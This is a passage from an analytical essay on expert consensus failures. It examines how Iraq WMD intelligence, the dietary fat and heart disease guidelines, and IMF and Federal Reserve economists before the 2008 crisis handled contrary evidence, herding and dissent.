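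Analysts attributed the empty vaccine institute to the inspectors' inexperience, and the CIA suggested that Iraq was fooling the nuclear inspectors. These explanations were possible, since Iraq had fooled inspectors before, but an empty site should still have lowered confidence somewhat. Suppose an analyst was 90% sure that Iraq had an active programme, and each round of inspections had an independent 50% chance of exposing such a programme if it existed. One fruitless round should have lowered that confidence to about 82%, and three rounds to about 53%. An analyst who explained every empty site by good hiding would stay at 90% however many rounds found nothing. The WMD Commission made a similar criticism of the case for the tubes, calling it a theory that "almost could not be disproved".

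In *The mother of all post-mortems*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (2017) found it puzzling that neither American nor British intelligence reconsidered in the last month before the war, when Saddam was finally cooperating and the inspectors were still finding nothing. He suspects that American officers had realised by the end of 2002 that war was coming whatever they said, and had "essentially stopped doing serious and unbiased work". The CIA manager's reply about Curveball fits this conjecture.

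### Did the allies agree independently?

Other major intelligence services also thought Iraq had banned weapons, as defenders of the American agencies point out. But the services had not reached that view entirely separately, which makes their agreement weaker support. The Germans supplied Curveball's reports to the Americans, so an agreement between the two about mobile factories would have been one man's story counted twice. Until 1998 the American agencies had also depended heavily on UN inspectors for information about the weapons, and other governments had the inspectors' findings too. Every service could also see that Saddam had hidden weapons before and was obstructing inspectors again.

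American and British intelligence worked separately on some questions, and were more likely to differ on those. BASIC (2018), a security research group, reports that the two concealed information from each other and reached contradictory conclusions about the uranium and the tubes. Jervis adds that the British were generally less worried about Iraq's nuclear capabilities, though more confident that it had sought uranium in Africa. Britain also had bad sources of its own, one of which described glass spheres full of poison gas. British intelligence thought this account credible, while noting how much the spheres resembled a weapon in the film *The Rock*.

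The allies' agreement was therefore some check on American judgment, but a much weaker one than one would expect from the number of intelligence services that agreed. They mostly shared the general suspicion that Saddam had kept banned weapons, and they all had much the same evidence for it. Their agreement gave little support to the details that made the Estimate alarming.

### Jervis's objection

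In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), Jervis argued that the inquiries had made the error look easier to avoid than it was. Saddam had used chemical weapons in the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that his nuclear programme was far more advanced than American intelligence had thought. He then lied to inspectors for years, even though sanctions were badly hurting his country. The most plausible explanation was that he had something to hide, and almost nobody guessed that he had secretly disarmed and was still behaving as though he hadn't. Jervis thought better procedures would mainly have made the analysts less confident, without leading them to the opposite conclusion.

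Jervis also warns that every inquiry of this kind relies on hindsight. If searchers had found active weapons programmes, few people would have cared that the analysts had been too certain or had overrated their sources. This warning applies less to evidence from before the invasion, including the Energy Department's papers of 2001, the fabrication warning of May 2002 and the written dissents in the Estimate.

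The WMD Commission accepted much of Jervis's case. It did not blame the agencies for suspecting that Iraq had kept some weapons, and noted that only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew about some of his decisions to disarm. It objected that analysts had turned a reasonable hypothesis into a presumption and begun to demand proof that Iraq did not have weapons. Jervis is most convincing on chemical and biological weapons, where no agency dissented and careful analysts would probably still have said that Iraq "may" have them. He is less convincing on the nuclear programme. In December 2000 the agencies had agreed that Iraq did not appear to have restarted it, and if they had read the evidence on the tubes properly, they would have had little reason to change their minds.

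### The charge of political pressure

Many critics have a simpler explanation, that analysts told the government what it wanted to hear. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the sharp change in the agencies' judgments in 2002 "suggests, but does not prove" that policymakers' views had unduly influenced them.

The official inquiries mostly rejected the claim that political pressure explained the exaggeration. The Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence that it had. Vice President Dick Cheney visited the CIA about five to eight times between September 2001 and February 2003, but analysts who met him said he asked probing questions without pushing for a particular answer. Committee staff also contacted five people who supposedly knew of pressure, and none could name an analyst who had changed a judgment because of it. The WMD Commission reached the same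 conclusion. In Britain, the Butler review of 2004 found no deliberate distortion, but criticised the government's public dossier for not making clear how limited the intelligence was. The Chilcot inquiry, which reported in 2016, found no evidence that the prime minister's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text, but found that the government had described the threat with a certainty that the intelligence did not justify.

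These findings are weaker than they sound because they depend heavily on asking analysts whether they had given in to pressure, which few people would admit. A former official who reviewed the intelligence for the CIA told the committee that some people had complained to his team about the constant questioning, but he would not name them. On the day the report came out, the committee's vice chairman, John Rockefeller, said its members still disagreed about pressure, according to the Acronym Institute's *Senate Intelligence Committee Report on Pre-War Intelligence on Iraq* (2004). The committee had also put off examining how politicians used the intelligence. When it finished that work in 2008, Rockefeller said the administration had repeatedly presented unsubstantiated or contradicted intelligence as fact, according to FAS's *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*. Republicans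 on the committee disputed this.

The dates are better evidence about the role of political pressure than the interviews. The agencies raised their estimate of the biological threat in December 2000, before George W. Bush took office. The CIA settled on its theory about the tubes in April 2001, five months before the attacks of 11 September and well before the public campaign for war. Pressure is therefore unlikely to have created either belief, though it could still have made analysts slower to give them up. Politicians certainly made the case sound stronger in public than it was in the secret text.

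### How much herding explains

Herding explains little of the basic belief that Saddam was hiding weapons. Analysts could reach it without copying one another because they all had the same misleading evidence, much like the jurors in Dietrich and List's model. The certainty about germ weapons had more to do with a shared source, Curveball. Analysts at several agencies relied on him without knowing how doubtful his account was, partly because the CIA did not pass on everything it knew. They believed they had several witnesses, which was more a mistake in counting evidence than a case of following colleagues.

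The judgment on the tubes comes closest to herding. The CIA had access to the president and controlled much of the information. Several agencies and contractors adopted or supported its view, although the department that knew most about centrifuges had already published a better explanation. But two agencies dissented, and the final document included their reasons. A member of Congress who read the secret Estimate in October 2002 could have learned that the case for a nuclear programme was disputed, and by whom. Someone who read only the public version could have learned that "some" specialists disagreed about the tubes, but not that they included the government's own nuclear experts.

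## Checking how contrary results were treated: dietary fat and heart disease

The advice on dietary fat offers a longer record of how experts treat unwelcome results, because nutrition researchers had decades to consider diet trials that did not turn out as they expected, compared with the four months or so that American intelligence agencies had to consider what the inspectors found in Iraq. To check the dietary fat record, a critic lists the contrary findings, works out when each became public, and looks up whether later reviewers discussed them.

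People who say the experts were wrong about fat may have any of three claims in mind:

- Eating less fat of every kind prevents heart disease.
- Eating less saturated fat, which is common in meat, butter and cheese, prevents it.
- Replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat, which is common in corn, soybean and safflower oil, prevents it.

All three claims drew on the diet-heart hypothesis, which holds that saturated fat raises blood cholesterol, cholesterol builds up in the arteries, and clogged arteries cause heart attacks. Even under that hypothesis, the first claim was the weakest. Time's *Fats in the Blood* reported the American Medical Association's early view that merely cutting down on fat was not the way to lower cholesterol. The second claim is incomplete because the effect of giving up butter depends on what people eat instead.

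### From "no final proof" to "no doubt"

In 1957, a committee of the American Heart Association wrote of the "great pressure" on physicians to do something about heart attacks in fairly young people (quoted in Rothstein, 2023, *The Diet-Heart Hypothesis*). The committee found a statistical association between diet and heart disease but thought other causes might matter just as much.

Ancel Keys, a physiologist at the University of Minnesota, was more certain. He had argued since the early 1950s that Americans should get less than 30% of their calories from fat, and he helped write the association's next statement, published about three years later. It recommended eating less fat and replacing some saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat, under medical supervision, as "a possible means" of preventing heart attacks. According to Time's *Fat in the Fire*, the statement included the sentence "As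 yet there is no final proof", and Keys complained of "some undue pussyfooting".

By then Keys was running the Seven Countries Study, which followed nearly 13,000 middle-aged men in Finland, Greece, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and Yugoslavia. His team collected duplicates of the men's meals and analysed them chemically. Regions where men ate more saturated fat had higher average cholesterol and more heart disease. But the regions also differed in many other ways. Taubes (2001) points out in *The Soft Science of Dietary Fat* that the eastern Finns, who had a lot of heart disease, lived near the Arctic Circle and rarely had green vegetables.

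In 1969 a review panel of the National Heart Institute concluded that nobody knew whether changing people's diets had "any effect whatsoever on coronary heart disease". Edward Ahrens, whose laboratory had done much of the basic research on fat and cholesterol, chaired the panel. Two years later a government task force estimated that a decisive trial would cost $1 billion. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) instead paid for half a dozen smaller studies, which would take about a decade.

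Without waiting for them, a Senate committee under George McGovern heard two days of testimony in July 1976 and published its *Dietary Goals* the following January. Nick Mottern, a former labour reporter, wrote the document. He relied almost entirely on one Harvard nutritionist, Mark Hegsted, who knew that his own view was extreme. The committee told all Americans to keep fat below 30% of their calories and saturated fat below 10%, which the American Heart Association had until then advised for men at high risk. Hegsted told Taubes that "damn few people" supported this at the time.

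Hegsted then helped the Agriculture Department produce the first federal dietary guidelines, which told Americans in 1980 to avoid too much fat and saturated fat. Three months later the Food and Nutrition Board of the National Academy of Sciences disagreed, and advised healthy people only to watch their weight. Someone at the Agriculture Department told reporters that the board's chair and another member consulted for food companies, and that industry donations funded the board. This information was accurate and relevant, but it did not address the board's argument about the evidence. Newspapers questioned the board's objectivity, and the government kept its advice.

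The five smaller studies published their results between 1980 and 1984. Four compared the diets of men within each of Honolulu, Puerto Rico, Chicago and Framingham, and found no sign that those who ate less fat lived longer or had fewer heart attacks. In the fifth, men received help to eat less fat, stop smoking and control their blood pressure, and if anything the results suggested that eating less fat might shorten life. Taubes reports that the investigators blamed flaws in their methods each time. They may have been right, since it is hard to measure what people eat, but the same flaws weakened the studies that had linked fat to heart disease.

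The sixth study tested a drug, cholestyramine, on men whose cholesterol was higher than that of 95% of the population. Over seven years, 7.0% of the men on the drug had heart attacks, compared with 8.6% of those on a placebo. This was good evidence that lowering cholesterol helps such men. The investigators extended the conclusion to diet, to women, and to people with more ordinary cholesterol levels, though they had studied none of these.

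The NIH held a "consensus conference" that December. One leader of the drug trial, Basil Rifkind, chaired the planning committee, which chose another, Daniel Steinberg, to chair the expert panel. Ahrens and a few other sceptics spoke, but the panel included none of their doubts in its report. It also dropped the caveats from the earlier advice, which had been for patients under a doctor's supervision, and declared that there was "no doubt" that low-fat diets would give significant protection to every American over the age of two.

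### What reviewers did with four trials

By 1968 researchers had published four randomised trials of diet in people who already had heart disease. In Oslo, patients who replaced saturated with polyunsaturated fat had fewer repeat heart attacks, but the diet did not significantly change total deaths. The other three trials, two with vegetable oil and one with a low-fat diet, found no clear benefit. No comparable trial reported its heart results in full before the 1984 conference, so for 16 years every reviewer had the same four to discuss.

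*A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* (Leng, 2018) collected 62 reviews from 1969 to 1984 that discussed at least one of these trials, and recorded which of the trials each review cited.

| Reviewers' view of changing the diet | Reviews | Cited only the Oslo trial | Cited all four trials | Share of possible citations made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 28 | 23 | 1 | 33% |
| Undecided | 17 | 1 | 6 | 68% |
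| Unfavourable | 17 | 3 | 2 | 56% |

The omission matters because even if a diet does nothing, a single trial has about a one in forty chance of showing a statistically significant benefit. With four trials, the chance that at least one does so is almost one in ten. Someone who read only the favourable reviews would have thought a result like Oslo's was about a quarter as likely to occur by luck as it really was.

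Sceptics were selective too, as five of the 17 unfavourable reviews cited only trials that supported their side, but this was far more common among supporters. Leng offers two explanations and cannot choose between them. Reviewers may have decided first and picked the evidence afterwards, or they may have created a cascade by copying their references from earlier reviews without looking for more.

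In the same count, four of the 28 reviews from the first seven years were unfavourable, compared with 13 of the 34 that followed. Published opinion on these trials was becoming more divided as the conference approached.

### Two trials that took decades to come out

Two more trials ended in 1973. Both teams replaced saturated fat with oils rich in linoleic acid, the most common polyunsaturated fat, and both lowered participants' cholesterol.

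| | Minnesota Coronary Experiment | Sydney Diet Heart Study |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1968–73 | 1966–73 |
| Participants | 9,570 people in six mental hospitals and a nursing home | 458 men with a recent heart attack or severe angina |
| New diet | Corn oil and corn-oil margarine | Safflower oil and safflower-oil margarine |
| Fall in cholesterol | 13.8%, against 1.0% in the control group (patients who stayed at least a year) | 13.3%, against 5.5% in the control group |
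| Effect on deaths | No benefit | 17.6% died, against 11.8% in the control group |
| First published | Conference abstracts in 1975, full paper in 1989 | Total deaths in 1978 |
| Recovered later | Autopsies, and the link between cholesterol and death (2016) | Heart deaths in each group (2013) |

The Sydney team had kept its data on magnetic tape. Ramsden, Zamora and colleagues recovered the data and reported in *Use of dietary linoleic acid for secondary prevention of coronary heart disease* (2013) that 16.3% of the men on safflower oil (about 36 of 221) had died of heart disease, against 10.1% of the others (about 24 of 237). The difference is only just statistically significant, and a few deaths either way would have changed that. The Science Media Centre, which assesses research for journalists, fairly described the paper as clarifying a small study from 1978. The higher death rate had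 therefore been in print since 1978, but according to Leng, no review cited it until 1985.

The Minnesota trial was much bigger, and Keys co-led it. Staff served both groups similar-looking food from the same line, so neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was eating which diet. The 1989 paper, published nine years after the federal advice, reported 27.2 heart attacks and sudden deaths per 1,000 person-years on corn oil and 25.7 on the ordinary diet. *The Lipid–Heart Hypothesis and the Keys Equation Defined the Dietary Guidelines* (2024) repeats these figures.

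For *Re-evaluation of the traditional diet-heart hypothesis* (2016), Ramsden, Zamora and colleagues recovered more of the Minnesota records, including a 1981 master's thesis that nobody had cited. Patients whose cholesterol fell by a further 30 milligrams per decilitre had a 22% higher risk of death. This is weak evidence against corn oil, because the pattern was just as strong among patients on the ordinary diet and appeared only in people aged 65 or over. Serious illness lowers cholesterol, so some of these patients' cholesterol had probably fallen because they were dying. Adjusting for weight loss and falling blood pressure, two signs of frailty, did not remove the pattern, but may not have accounted for all of the illness.

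The autopsy results are more troubling but less complete. Pathologists had found signs of a heart attack in 31 of 76 patients on corn oil and in 16 of 73 on the ordinary diet. But Ramsden and colleagues recovered only 149 of the 295 autopsy files, and the findings in the rest are unknown.

Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Old data on dietary fats in context with current recommendations* replied that the Minnesota trial had serious limitations. The biggest was that only about a quarter of the patients stayed in hospital for a year or more. Arteries take decades to clog, so the trial could easily have missed a slow benefit. But the control group ate margarines and shortenings rich in trans fats, which are bad for the heart, so corn oil should have had an advantage.

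Nobody has shown that the Minnesota researchers hid their results. Ramsden and colleagues suggest that the researchers may have wanted to work out whether the theory or only the trial had failed, that suitable statistical methods were still new, and that journals might have rejected a paper so contrary to accepted opinion. Each is a reason to hold back a disappointing result longer than a pleasing one. If many teams do this, the published evidence will favour the accepted view even though no one has lied.

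### The cascade account

The journalist John Tierney, in *Diet and Fat* (2007), blamed the whole episode on an information cascade. In his account, Keys spoke first and confidently, the American Heart Association followed him, and doctors, McGovern's committee and the Agriculture Department followed the association. After the National Academy's board was attacked in 1980, scientists could see that dissent might damage their careers, and the cascade became a reputational one. Taubes tells much the same story but gives a larger role to politicians, officials and journalists who wanted simple advice.

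Tierney's column largely summarizes a book that Taubes published in 2007, so their verdicts are not independent. Anyone who counts both is making the mistake that Tierney describes. Taubes also had a rival theory to promote, that carbohydrates cause obesity, though he acknowledged it was unproved.

Tierney's best evidence is an exchange between McGovern and Ahrens. McGovern cited a survey in which 92% of "the world's leading doctors" endorsed low-fat advice. Ahrens answered that most of them did not work on the subject and knew it only secondhand. A cascade model fits these doctors well, because they had heard the specialists' verdict but had not examined the reasons for it. It doesn't fit the specialists, who had been publishing their data and arguing about it in journals for thirty years.

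Tierney also repeats a charge against Keys himself. In 1953 Keys published a graph of six countries in which heart disease rose with fat consumption. Data existed for 22, and Tierney says critics at the time noted that the correlation would have disappeared if Keys had used them all. Keys's defenders reply that it became weaker but did not disappear, and that the graph was a minor part of his case. They add that people confuse the graph with the Seven Countries Study, which began later and gathered its own data. Blackburn's *On the Trail of Heart Attacks in Seven Countries*, an insider's account, describes that study as a comparison of "contrasting populations". Choosing places for their contrast is a reasonable way to look for a pattern, although it can make the pattern look stronger than it is elsewhere. The accusation of cherry-picking is therefore at most partly right. The more serious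 weakness is that no comparison of countries, even a fair one, could separate the effect of fat from everything else that differed between places such as Crete and Finland.

The defenders' strongest argument concerns cholesterol. Taubes accepts that since 1984 trials have repeatedly shown that cholesterol-lowering drugs prevent heart attacks, at least in people at high risk. Feeding experiments also consistently show that replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat lowers LDL, the particles that carry cholesterol into the artery wall. Keys was right about both. But only trials that count heart attacks can settle whether the change of diet prevents them too, because, as Ramsden and colleagues point out, some treatments that lower LDL have had no clear effect on heart disease and others may even have increased it.

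### Which claims have held up

The claim about total fat has failed. Its largest test was the Women's Health Initiative, which enrolled nearly 49,000 American women and counselled about 19,500 of them to get only 20% of their calories from fat. Results published in 2006 showed that the low-fat group developed heart disease at about the same rate as the others. The group did not cut fat as far as the researchers had hoped, so the trial cannot rule out a small benefit from a stricter diet. It does show that years of intensive counselling did very little to prevent heart disease, and ordinary public advice is much weaker than such counselling.

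The American Heart Association has since quietly dropped the claim. *The Facts on Fats* (2015), the association's history of its own advice, states that the association "does not advise a low-fat diet" and stresses that its advice on saturated fat has been consistent. Its timeline shows that the association told people to keep total fat to 30% of calories or less from 1986 to 2000, and accepted up to 35% in 2006.

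The claim about polyunsaturated fat has better support, but experts still dispute it. In studies that follow large groups of people over time, those who eat more of it have fewer heart problems. According to *Saturated Fatty Acids and Cardiovascular Disease* (2017), replacing 5% of calories from saturated fat with linoleic acid was associated with 9% fewer coronary events and 13% fewer coronary deaths. *The Effects of Linoleic Acid Consumption on Lipid Risk Markers* (2020) cites an analysis of 30 such studies that found fewer heart problems in people with higher levels of linoleic acid in their blood and tissue. These measurements don't depend on people remembering what they ate. However, people who choose vegetable oil may also smoke less and exercise more, and researchers can only partly adjust for this.

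The randomised trials avoid that problem, but they are few and mostly old. When Ramsden and colleagues pooled five of them in 2016, their best estimate was 13% more heart deaths on the vegetable oils, but the range, from 17% fewer to 54% more, was too wide to show either benefit or harm. Their 2013 analysis suggested that the kind of oil matters. Four trials that also increased omega-3 fats, another polyunsaturated type found in fish and some seeds, showed 21% fewer cardiovascular deaths, while results from three that increased linoleic acid alone tended towards harm.

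In 2020 Lee Hooper and colleagues reviewed the longer trials of cutting saturated fat for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. They found fewer cardiovascular events among people who cut down, and larger benefits where cholesterol fell further, but little or no effect on deaths. The review is the best support for the second claim. Much of the disagreement between reviewers comes from whether they count heart attacks or deaths and which of the old trials they consider good enough to include.

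It helps to keep the claims separate because an expert can dispute the consensus on one and defend it on another, as the Harvard epidemiologist Walter Willett did. He told Taubes that the government had never had strong evidence for its advice on total fat, and his own long-running studies of nurses and other health workers found no link between total fat and heart disease. But when the *BMJ* published the Minnesota data in 2016, Willett warned in a letter to the journal that reversing the move to polyunsaturated fat "would almost certainly result in great harm".

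### The guidelines of January 2026

The current US guidelines still limit saturated fat to 10% of calories, but the accompanying food pyramid prominently shows steak, butter, cheese and whole milk. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Dietary Guidelines for Americans 2025-2030* puts the limit at about 22 grams for someone who eats 2,000 calories a day. Three recommended servings of full-fat dairy contain 17 grams, and a tablespoon of butter adds seven, so the person is over the limit before eating any meat.

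The government rejected its own advisory committee's report, which had taken two years, and commissioned a separate review. Some of the new reviewers disclosed financial ties to the beef and dairy industries. Deirdre Tobias, a Harvard nutritionist who served on the rejected committee, objected that nobody had said who wrote the guidelines or why they had reopened certain questions. In 1980, defenders of the official advice had used industry ties to discredit its critics, and critics of the new advice now used the same argument against it. The ties are a good reason to check how the new reviewers selected studies, but they don't show that the reviewers were wrong.

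### Herding, money or a hard question

Industry money doesn't explain the failure well, because industries spent it on both sides. When the American Heart Association first recommended vegetable oil, the National Dairy Council attacked the statement, and the makers of Mazola and Wesson oil took out full-page advertisements to publicise it. The meat, egg and dairy industries later lost the argument over the federal guidelines, though they got McGovern's committee to soften its advice on meat. Their main effect may have been to make honest critics look as if industry had paid for their views. Hegsted, who had been on the winning side, later complained that anyone who worked with industry "was blackballed".

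The difficulty of the research explains much more. Heart disease takes decades to develop, few people keep to a diet for that long, and people who eat less of one food eat more of another. A decisive trial was too expensive, and the trials researchers could afford were too small or too short. As a result, competent scientists disagreed about the evidence for a generation.

The difficulty cannot explain why the 1984 panel said "no doubt". Rifkind defended the decision to give advice by saying that "if you don't make a decision, the consequences can be great as well". That is a sound argument for recommending a diet that is probably useful and probably safe, but not for concealing that it was a gamble. Herding helps to explain the false certainty. Doctors adopted a verdict they had not examined, and favourable reviewers reported only one trial out of four, although some of them may just have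 chosen the result they liked. The rest of it came from the choice of panel, which made one side of a divided field look like the whole field.

An observer at the conference could have discovered much of this. Leng's count uses only papers in print by 1984, and the higher death rate in Sydney had been public for six years. The observer could not have seen the Minnesota autopsies, but could have noticed that the trial lacked a full report. It was the largest trial ever to test the theory, and its leaders, who included the theory's best-known advocate, had still not published one eleven years after the trial ended in 1973.

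## Finding out what disagreement cost: economists before the 2008 crisis

Counting citations shows which results experts ignored, but not how many experts kept quiet about their doubts for fear of hurting their careers. To find that out, a critic looks for people who disagreed and traces what happened to them. It also helps to compare what experts told powerful audiences with what they told less powerful ones.

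The years before the 2008 financial crisis are a good period to try this on because two institutions kept records of their internal arguments, which researchers have since read. They are the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors its member countries' economies and lends to those in trouble, and the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. The records are better evidence about economists who advised governments than about the profession as a whole.

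### What economists believed

By the mid-2000s, many economists thought a serious financial crisis in a rich country had become unlikely. They called the steady growth since the 1980s the Great Moderation. They also thought new financial products made the system safer by spreading risk among investors who could bear it.

In 2004 Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, concluded, "at least tentatively", that the Fed had successfully handled the collapse in share prices a few years earlier by dealing with "the bubble's consequences rather than the bubble itself". In December 2006 his successor, Ben Bernanke, told colleagues that the troubled sectors, mainly housing, were "about 15 percent of the economy as compared with 85 percent" for the rest. Both statements appear in *What Were They Thinking?* (Golub, Kaya and Reay, 2015), a study of the Fed's records. Bernanke's percentages left out what banks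 would lose if homeowners stopped paying their mortgages.

The belief that risk had been spread safely depended on how firms packaged mortgages. They pooled thousands of loans and sold the repayments in layers. The bottom layer, about 3% of the pool, took the first losses, and a middle layer took the next 15–20%. Investors in the top layer lost money only if about a fifth of the loans failed, so rating agencies typically gave it their highest grade.

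Suppose a pool holds 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and its top layer loses money only if at least 20 default. If borrowers default independently, the chance of that is about one in ten million. Now suppose there is a one in ten chance of a nationwide slump in which each borrower has a 30% chance of defaulting, and that defaults are otherwise rare enough to keep the average at 5%. The top layer then loses money about one time in ten. Investors who ignored the possibility of a nationwide slump made the same kind of mistake as someone who assumes that a hundred experts formed their opinions independently.

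### Reassuring headlines and buried warnings

The fullest account of the IMF's part is *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by its Independent Evaluation Office, which works separately from IMF management. The evaluators read internal and published documents, mainly from 2004 to 2007, and interviewed staff, board members and officials from member countries. They asked whether the IMF had noticed the growing dangers and told its members about them. They did not blame it for failing to predict the crisis.

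In April 2004, the IMF's main forecast, the *World Economic Outlook*, called the prospects "among the rosiest" in a decade, and two years later it described "an extraordinary purple patch". In April 2007, a few months before credit markets seized up, it predicted that "world growth will continue to be strong" and judged that the risks had declined since the previous September.

A second IMF publication, the *Global Financial Stability Report*, did discuss many of the relevant dangers. It warned that easy money was pushing up asset prices, that credit risk was moving out of banks, and that complex products might be hard to sell in a panic. But it didn't estimate how large the losses could be, and it opened by assuring readers that the system was sound. Many of the officials the evaluators interviewed admitted that they had time to read only the executive summaries. In a separate survey, almost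 half the respondents from the departments that handle individual countries said they seldom or never used the report. Unlike the public version of the Iraq Estimate, the report kept its caveats, but few of the people who needed them would see them.

For years before 2008, IMF economists warned of a different crisis from the one that happened. The United States was importing far more than it exported and borrowing the difference abroad, and they worried that foreigners might suddenly sell their dollars. When the crisis came, investors bought dollars for safety. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Macroeconomics Predicted the Wrong Crisis* argues that many leading macroeconomists also warned of the wrong crisis, and that their warnings distracted attention from the one that did happen. It is therefore unfair to summarize the consensus as a belief that nothing could go wrong.

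### What IMF staff said about speaking up

Several senior staff told the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office that expressing strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career". Others said that opinions tended to "gravitate toward the middle", and that nobody was penalised for a conventional assessment that turned out to be wrong. Governments rarely asked the IMF to replace the head or a member of the team that assessed their economy, but staff across the organisation knew that it happened. One staff member said that "you cannot speak truth to authorities" because "you're owned by these governments".

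The evaluators found no overt American pressure to change the IMF's messages about the United States. Biagio Bossone, who contributed to the evaluation, argued in a VoxEU column written in a personal capacity that the United States hardly needed to apply any. In his view, it had long set the IMF's priorities as the largest shareholder, including the IMF's attention to exchange rates. The United States also turned down repeated requests for a full examination of its financial system. An examination might not have helped much, since Britain agreed to one in 2006 and the IMF called Britain's banking system one of the strongest in the advanced economies.

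The interviews took place after the crisis, which weakens them as evidence of fear. An IMF economist who reports having given in to pressure has an excuse, because it is less embarrassing to have been afraid to speak than to have noticed nothing, whereas an intelligence analyst who says the same about Iraq is admitting a fault. The evaluation also does not describe anyone whose career suffered for warning about the banks.

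Two things support the staff's account. First, reviewers had found the problem before the crisis, so it wasn't an excuse made up afterward. A 1995 report said the IMF's culture did not encourage frank discussion of risks, and a 1999 report urged managers to back staff who gave frank advice. Second, the IMF wrote differently about large and small countries. The same unit covered Ireland and Britain, which both had property booms. It warned the Irish that an overheated property market could hurt their financial system. For Britain, it discussed how a fall in house prices would affect consumer spending, but not how it would affect the banks.

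One sign of a reputational cascade is that people say different things to different audiences. But the unit may have trusted British regulators more, and even in Ireland a 2006 assessment called the outlook for the financial system positive. Switzerland is a useful comparison because it is a major financial centre whose officials welcomed criticism. IMF staff raised concerns there about the borrowing and foreign exposure of the two largest banks, although the IMF's main report on the country in 2007 played down the dangers.

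### The warning system that left out rich countries

In 2001, after a series of crises in poorer countries, the IMF launched the Vulnerability Exercise. Several departments pooled their data to identify countries with weak government finances, fragile banks or too much foreign debt. It seems to have worked fairly well. Using data from September 2007, the exercise gave a rating of medium or high vulnerability to every emerging economy that later asked for an IMF rescue programme.

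The IMF's Vulnerability Exercise, which assessed countries' risk of crisis, covered only emerging markets, although several rich countries had recently had serious financial crises. Some senior staff and board members suggested including rich countries as early as 2003–04. The evaluators could not fully establish why the IMF decided against it, but some senior staff said it would have been uncomfortable to tell rich countries' governments that they were being included. If that was the reason, the fear of giving offence stopped economists from collecting evidence that might have changed their minds, as well as from saying what they knew.

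In 2009 the IMF built a version for advanced economies. When staff ran it on data that had been available in 2006, it rated the United States, Britain and Iceland at high risk of a financial crisis in 2007. The evaluators cautioned that its designers had the benefit of hindsight. Because the designers already knew which countries had got into trouble and roughly why, they could choose indicators that would have flagged those countries. To test the method properly, they would have to fix the indicators in advance and count false alarms as well as hits. Still, the result suggests that ignorance of the basic figures was not the main obstacle to foreseeing the crisis.

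### Rajan's warning

Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's chief economist, gave the best-known early warning in August 2005, at the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He accepted that new financial products could spread risk, but argued that under some conditions they could leave countries more exposed than before. Fund managers had growing incentives to take risks, and low interest rates made this worse. If confidence failed, banks might stop lending to one another, and a shortage of cash could turn into a crisis. Rajan wanted supervisors to be more vigilant, and concluded that "we should be prepared for the low probability but highly costly downturn".

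The IMF put the speech on its website, and Rajan repeated the argument in articles and at other events. But his views did not change the IMF's work programme or the forecasts and financial reports it published afterwards. When the evaluators asked why, the most common answer was that colleagues thought the danger was remote because they saw financial markets as inherently stable. Some people said that others at the IMF had objected to Rajan taking the lead on finance.

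If the common answer is right, Rajan's colleagues ignored him because they disagreed with him, and fear played little part. He had called the downturn improbable himself, so someone could have accepted his whole argument and still put other work first. We can learn little from his career about how dissent affected an ordinary official. He was on leave from a professorship at the University of Chicago, so he had a job to return to, and he later ran India's central bank.

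### What the Fed's transcripts contain

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, meets eight times a year and publishes full transcripts five years later. The transcripts are better evidence than interviews because the members spoke before they knew what would happen, although they knew the public would eventually read their words.

Golub and colleagues counted terms in every meeting from 2003 to 2007. Terms related to inflation usually came up hundreds of times in a meeting, and those related to growth nearly as often. Members hardly mentioned subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) or the new financial products until 2007. Of the about 1,200 other documents the Fed published each year in the early 2000s, only two to four touched on subprime lending or the packaging of mortgages.

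Word counts measure attention, and a committee that sets interest rates will naturally talk about inflation. The transcripts themselves give a better idea of what members believed. In June 2005 the committee discussed housing at length. One staff economist estimated that houses might be overvalued by as much as 20%, while another thought that solid fundamentals could explain the prices. Governor Susan Bies worried that lenders were repeating the risky practices of the past, and Cathy Minehan, president of the Boston Fed, wondered about "newer, more intricate, and untested" products. Michael Moskow of the Chicago Fed "found the information comforting". By the end of the second day, Bies too said she was not overly concerned, because banks had record profits and a "huge cushion" of capital.

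The committee also had a precedent it didn't use. In 1998 the Fed had arranged the rescue of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had borrowed heavily to trade complex products. Governor Laurence Meyer told colleagues at the time that this was "an important episode for us to study". Members mentioned the fund only twice, in passing, at their meetings between 1999 and 2006.

Golub and colleagues conclude that the Fed knew about the dangers but never gave them sustained attention, and they test several explanations. They found no evidence that the financial industry had corrupted officials, though public transcripts are unlikely to contain any. Greenspan's faith in free markets explains part of this inattention, but he also accepted that bubbles occur and that traders misjudge risk. The committee as a whole assumed that its main job was to control inflation, that investors would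 police one another, and that it could repair the damage after a bubble burst.

Economic models had an indirect effect. The Fed's main model assumed that house prices affected the economy mostly by making consumers feel richer or poorer. In September 2007 the research director, David Stockton, told the committee that much of what had happened in the markets "doesn't even directly feed into our models". But committee members rarely appealed to academic theory. Between 1996 and 2007 none of them mentioned the efficient markets hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect all available information, which critics often blame for the crisis.

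The fourth explanation is routine, which Golub and colleagues consider crucial. Members spoke in turn for about five minutes each, so one member's worry could easily go unanswered. Once, in 2005, after Bies asked about the market in mortgage securities, Greenspan suggested a coffee break. The committee also wanted to present a united front to the public. Baerg and Lowe (2018) add that a dominant chair and members' similar education can make it harder to cast a dissenting vote. Staff from the division that supervised banks rarely attended. In their VoxEU summary, Golub and colleagues report that in March 2008 Eric Rosengren, by then president of the Boston Fed, suggested inviting them more often. This account is plausible, but the study covers only one central bank, so it cannot show whether different routines would have changed the result.

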